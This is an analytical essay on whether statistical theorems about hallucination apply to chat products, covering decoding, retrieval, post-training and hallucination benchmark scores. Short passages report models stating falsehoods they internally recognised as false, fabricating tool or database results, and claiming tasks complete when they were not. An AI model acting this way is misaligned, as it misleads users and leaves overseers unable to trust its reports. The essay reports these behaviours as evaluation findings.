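A chat product's responses come from more than a base model. Developers have trained the network further, a decoding program chooses the words, and the product may search the web, run code or decline to answer. Several networks may also share the work. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, hands some requests about hacking, biology and AI research to other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The product as a whole still gives each possible response to a prompt some probability, perhaps zero, so a theorem about probability distributions can apply to it if the theorem's assumptions hold.

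| Result | Data and truth | Prompts | Calibration | Does a chat model meet this? | What survives if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | At least one plausible string is false | Any | Not needed | Only if decoding never cuts off unlikely tokens | Nothing |
| Calibration bound | Independent documents from an error-free source; unseen facts equally likely to be true; falsehoods far outnumber facts | None, or always the same one | Needed over facts, and subtracted if imperfect | No | A reason to expect guesses to fail on missing facts, but no minimum error rate |
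| Is-It-Valid bound | Error-free source | Same mix in training and use | δ must be small | No | A tradeoff between errors and δ |
| Generation in the limit | True examples only; a known list of candidate languages includes the target | None in the basic version | Not needed | No, because users choose the subject and nobody has such a list | The general point that narrower output can be safer |
| Diagonalisation | Any computable truth, with one right response to each prompt | Every possible prompt | Not needed | Mostly, but it faces only one truth | Errors under some possible truth, at no stated rate |
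| Innovation bound | Unseen statements equally likely to be true, and few of them true | None | Not needed | Only for arbitrary facts that it can't look up | For those facts, nearly every specific new statement is false |

Full support is the easiest of these assumptions to remove. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs most reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at 0, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The decoding program divides the network's scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. At 0.6 every token keeps some probability, but unlikely tokens become much less likely. A continuation that scores 20 below the best one drops from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the best one's probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Lowering the temperature doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, because 365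 equal scores stay equal after the division.

### What users ask

The calibration bound and the Is-It-Valid bound both apply to error rates measured over the mix of subjects in the training data, but users may ask a chat model about a very different mix. For example, writers mention famous people far more often than obscure ones, while a user may be looking for a detail that few texts mention.

Suppose well-known facts make up 95% of the factual statements in the training text and obscure facts make up 5%. A model has learned all the well-known facts and 40% of the obscure ones, and it guesses the rest wrongly. On questions with the same mix as the training text, its error rate is 3%. The same model has an error rate of 30% if half of users' questions are about obscure facts, and zero if none are.

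Part of a lower bound on errors still applies to a deployed model if users ask every kind of question reasonably often. If each kind is at least half as common among users as in the training mix, the error rate for users is at least half the rate for that mix. But to use this rule, a developer would have to compare how often each individual question appears among users and in the training mix, and the guarantee drops to zero if users never ask one of the questions in the mix.

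Some questions also have no right answer because their premise is false, like the request to name the 15 Elves of San Salami. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reports that the model scored 80.0% for honesty on such questions, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier Claude model. The correct reply is to point out the mistake, which doesn't require any fact the model lacks. The theorems about missing facts therefore don't explain the remaining 20%.

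### Training that rewards answers

Cross-entropy pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies of text, but later training uses other objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A reward for a good answer doesn't penalise a model for giving that answer more often than people write it, so the argument that δ should be small no longer holds. In tests of open models, calibration also got worse after post-training.

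The Is-It-Valid inequality remains true for any distribution, including a chat model's. It can be rearranged as

err + δ ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E|

In the earlier example, the source states the birthdays of 100 people and a model has learned 80 of them. Suppose "I don't know" counts as valid, although the source never includes it. The model guesses for 5 of the other 20 people and replies "I don't know" for the remaining 15. Its error rate is about 0.05 and its δ is 0.15. The right-hand side is 0.197, so the inequality holds narrowly. Declining for one more person lowers the error rate by about 0.01 and raises δ by 0.01. If the model declines for all 20, it makes no errors.

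For a chat model, the inequality describes a trade-off between calibration and errors and doesn't set a minimum error rate. The innovation bound has no calibration term, so post-training doesn't weaken it by making the model less calibrated.

Post-training can also change what a model knows. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. They also cite a 2018 algorithm in which a judge, such as a person, checks whether particular outputs are valid during training. This algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

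A chat model can also state falsehoods when it has the relevant knowledge. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training can also teach a model to state such falsehoods when instructed to. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same network as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, on prompts that push a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. Mythos 5.1 contradicted them more often than other recent Claude models did. For example, when instructed to, it wrote that the moon landing was fake, even though it had identified the claim as false in its written reasoning.

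Anthropic's researchers also examined the network's internal activations in conversations that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model made something up while its activations appeared to represent the content as made up. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. But they show that a chat model's false statement is not always its best guess at an unknown fact, which is how the statistical theorems treat it.

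### Search and retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Many chat products do this with web pages or a company's files. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer hallucinations with search than without it.

Search changes which facts are missing, because a birthday absent from the training data may be on a web page that the system can open. The relevant missing mass for a chat product is therefore the probability that a user asks for a fact that is in neither the training data nor any source the system can search. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so an event from July is missing for the network alone, but the system can look it up if it has a search engine.

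Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and 200 of them concern facts that the network hasn't learned. The searchable documents contain the answers to 150 of those. Search finds the right passage for 135, and the model reads it correctly for 128.

| System | Questions without evidence | False answers if it guesses | False answers if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 200 | about 200 | 0 |
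| Network with search | 65 | about 72 | 7 |

Search removes most of the errors made by a system that guesses. For a system that always declines without evidence, search adds 128 correct answers and 7 errors. In practice, a system falls between these two, and its error rate depends on how often it guesses on the 65 questions for which search found nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when search doesn't produce a confident answer.

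In principle, Kalai and Vempala's theorem could cover such a system, because it holds for any algorithm that turns a collection of documents into a distribution over statements. One would then calculate the singleton rate over the training text and the searchable documents together. But the Good-Turing estimate assumes a random sample, and neither a company's files nor the web pages in a search index are random samples. The theorem would also require calibration, and there is no particular reason to expect a chat model to stay calibrated.

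The innovation bound needs a similar adjustment. A statement that the model copies from a search result is absent from the training data, but it isn't one of the equally uncertain statements that the theorem covers. Only statements absent from both the training data and the retrieved passages should count as new.

Retrieval can also help with facts that were in the training data but the network stored poorly, such as the titles of well-known papers.

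The retrieved passage may itself be wrong. If the model repeats a wrong birthday from a web page, its answer will pass a test that checks it against the retrieved text but fail one that checks it against a register of births.

### Errors about a supplied document

Researchers often separate extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract with a 30-day notice period, and the model writes 60 days. The correct number was in the prompt, so no lower bound based on missing facts applies. A classifier given the contract could also tell the right number from the wrong one, so err_iiv can be zero for this task, in which case the Is-It-Valid bound gives no minimum.

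A developer can eliminate some of these errors. If the model may only quote the document, a short program can search the text for each quotation and delete any that doesn't match exactly. Paraphrases are harder to check, because a person or a program has to judge whether the document supports them. Suppose 95% of a model's claims about a document are correct, and a checker accepts 98% of the correct claims and 10% of the incorrect ones. About 0.5% of the accepted claims are incorrect, down from 5% before checking. This works because the document contains the evidence the checker needs.

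Even so, models misreport what is in front of them and describe things that aren't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports on two sets of prompts designed to provoke the second error. One set called for capabilities the model did not have, and the other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything on only 26.0% of the prompts in the first set. Earlier models often wrote fake results as if a database or a command line had produced them. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the same kind of prompt, usually by explaining that it lacked the tool and suggesting an alternative, and on 93.8% of the prompts with missing content.

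The failure rate fell from 74% to 15% between two models from the same company, which is good evidence that most of these errors were avoidable. To improve, the models only had to respond correctly when something was visibly missing from the prompt, which doesn't require learning any arbitrary facts.

Anthropic also audits its models with AI investigators that hold many conversations with the model under test. One measure, "input hallucination", covers invented or materially misreported files, tool results and earlier user messages. Another covers false claims that a task is complete. Mythos 5.1 did better on both than earlier models in about 4,100 investigations. The audit combines severity and frequency into a single score of up to 10, so it doesn't show what share of replies contain such errors.

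Independent tests have begun to penalise these errors heavily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges compare each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A similar test on medical records accepts an answer only if it is complete and none of its claims contradict the record.

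### Reasoning and calculation

Reasoning helps most when the prompt or the model's memory already contains everything needed for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 can count the letters in a word by spelling it out, and a program that counts characters is even more reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that search may not help with counting mistakes, because the difficulty is in the calculation. Even a model that can run code can't quickly break a cipher if nobody has a fast algorithm for breaking it.

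Reasoning can also recover facts that no text states directly. If the training data include "Ben was born on 4 May" and "Ana was born ten days before Ben", a model can combine them to give Ana's birthday as 24 April, even if the data never state that date. Her birthday then counts as missing under Good-Turing, but it isn't arbitrary. An estimate of unavoidable error for a reasoning model should leave out facts that follow from others it can recall.

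Reasoning helps only to a limited extent when the evidence is incomplete. If a text places Kalai's birthday in autumn, about 91 dates remain possible, so a guess has a 1 in 91 chance of being right, up from 1 in 365, but is still almost always wrong. Further reasoning can't narrow the dates unless it brings in another fact, which fits the recall experiments by Davidson and colleagues.

### Answers with many claims

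Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes at most one factoid per document, but a chat model's answer may contain dozens. A quoted error rate can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per claim or per answer.

Kalai and colleagues define the error rate per answer, so the rate for long answers can be much higher than the rate for the individual claims in them. Suppose a biography contains 40 claims and each has a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, 33% of such biographies contain at least one false claim. If the errors all fall in the same few biographies, the share could be as low as 1%, and it can't exceed 40% however the errors are distributed.

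Long answers also give a model more choice about which facts to include. Someone who asks for a birthday wants one specific fact, but a biography can leave out the date of birth and include only what the model recalls well. In this respect, open-ended writing is closer to generation in the limit, where the learner succeeds by keeping to safe strings. Answers written this way have gaps, so Anthropic's audit measures important omissions separately.

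### How often current models err

Tests of factual recall now commonly separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. One of the larger tests, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, in October 2026. Models take the test without search or other tools, so it measures what they can recall.

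Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

- accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions;
- the net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

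This hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, so it differs from the rate in the theorems, which is the share of all outputs that are false.

Which of two leading models ranks higher depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated from these, if partial answers count as zero in the net score.

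| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial answer or abstention | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate as the test defines it | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, among questions fully answered | about 24% | about 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many false answers. For every hundred questions, it fully answers about 27 more, with about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half a point per wrong answer.

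Anthropic found the same pattern among its own models. On a public subset of the original test, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The difference between their net scores was within the margin of error.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because by this definition a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older question set in September 2026, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

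Net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. By April 2026 the best score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis. The most accurate model then, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly but scored only 20, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The best score on version 1.1 is 54, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer, which lowered most models' scores.

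Small differences between published scores mean little, because the same network can get quite different results. Anthropic's net score for Mythos 5.1 was 0.57, or 57 on the scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has the same network, a score of 43 on the older questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) had publicly released 600 of those questions and stated that models performed similarly on them and on the full set. With 600 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 14 points. The gap may be due to Fable's stricter safeguards, the prompts, the amount of reasoning or the grading, but the cause can't be identified from the published figures.

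The results for other tests are less detailed. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a successor to SimpleQA, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. Without a figure for abstentions, we can't tell whether Mythos Preview's other 29.8% were mostly false answers or mostly refusals.

### Why these scores don't test the theorems

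Neither Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% nor Fable 5.1's 22% supports or refutes the claim that models must hallucinate, because the theorems don't predict a number for either model. The calibration bound, for example, requires a singleton rate and a miscalibration over facts, and the developers publish neither.

Knowing the singleton rate wouldn't be enough either. Suppose it were 20%, and the test questions followed the same mix as the training data. An error rate of 5% would then imply a miscalibration of at least about 0.15, which is possible after post-training. An error rate of 40% would also be consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum. The theorem would be in doubt only if a model were known to be well calibrated over facts and had an error rate far below the singleton rate.

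The people who write a test also decide how hard it is. If a model gets 20% of 6,000 questions wrong, and the testers drop 3,000 that it answered correctly, its error rate doubles without any change in the model. Because the questions come from authoritative sources, every answer is already written down, and many are probably in the training data, perhaps several times. A wrong answer may therefore reflect poor recall rather than missing mass.

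Test scores are even less relevant to the results about computation. A lookup table with the 3,000 correct answers would get a perfect score, but diagonalisation would still apply to it, because the table would be wrong about some other prompt under some possible truth. A model with full support could also get a perfect score, because an error with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in 3,000 answers.

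The innovation bound comes closest to a prediction about chat models. When a system is asked about arbitrary facts absent from everything it has seen, nearly all its specific answers should be false. To check this, testers would need to know which questions concern such facts, and if the training data is private, only the developer could tell them.
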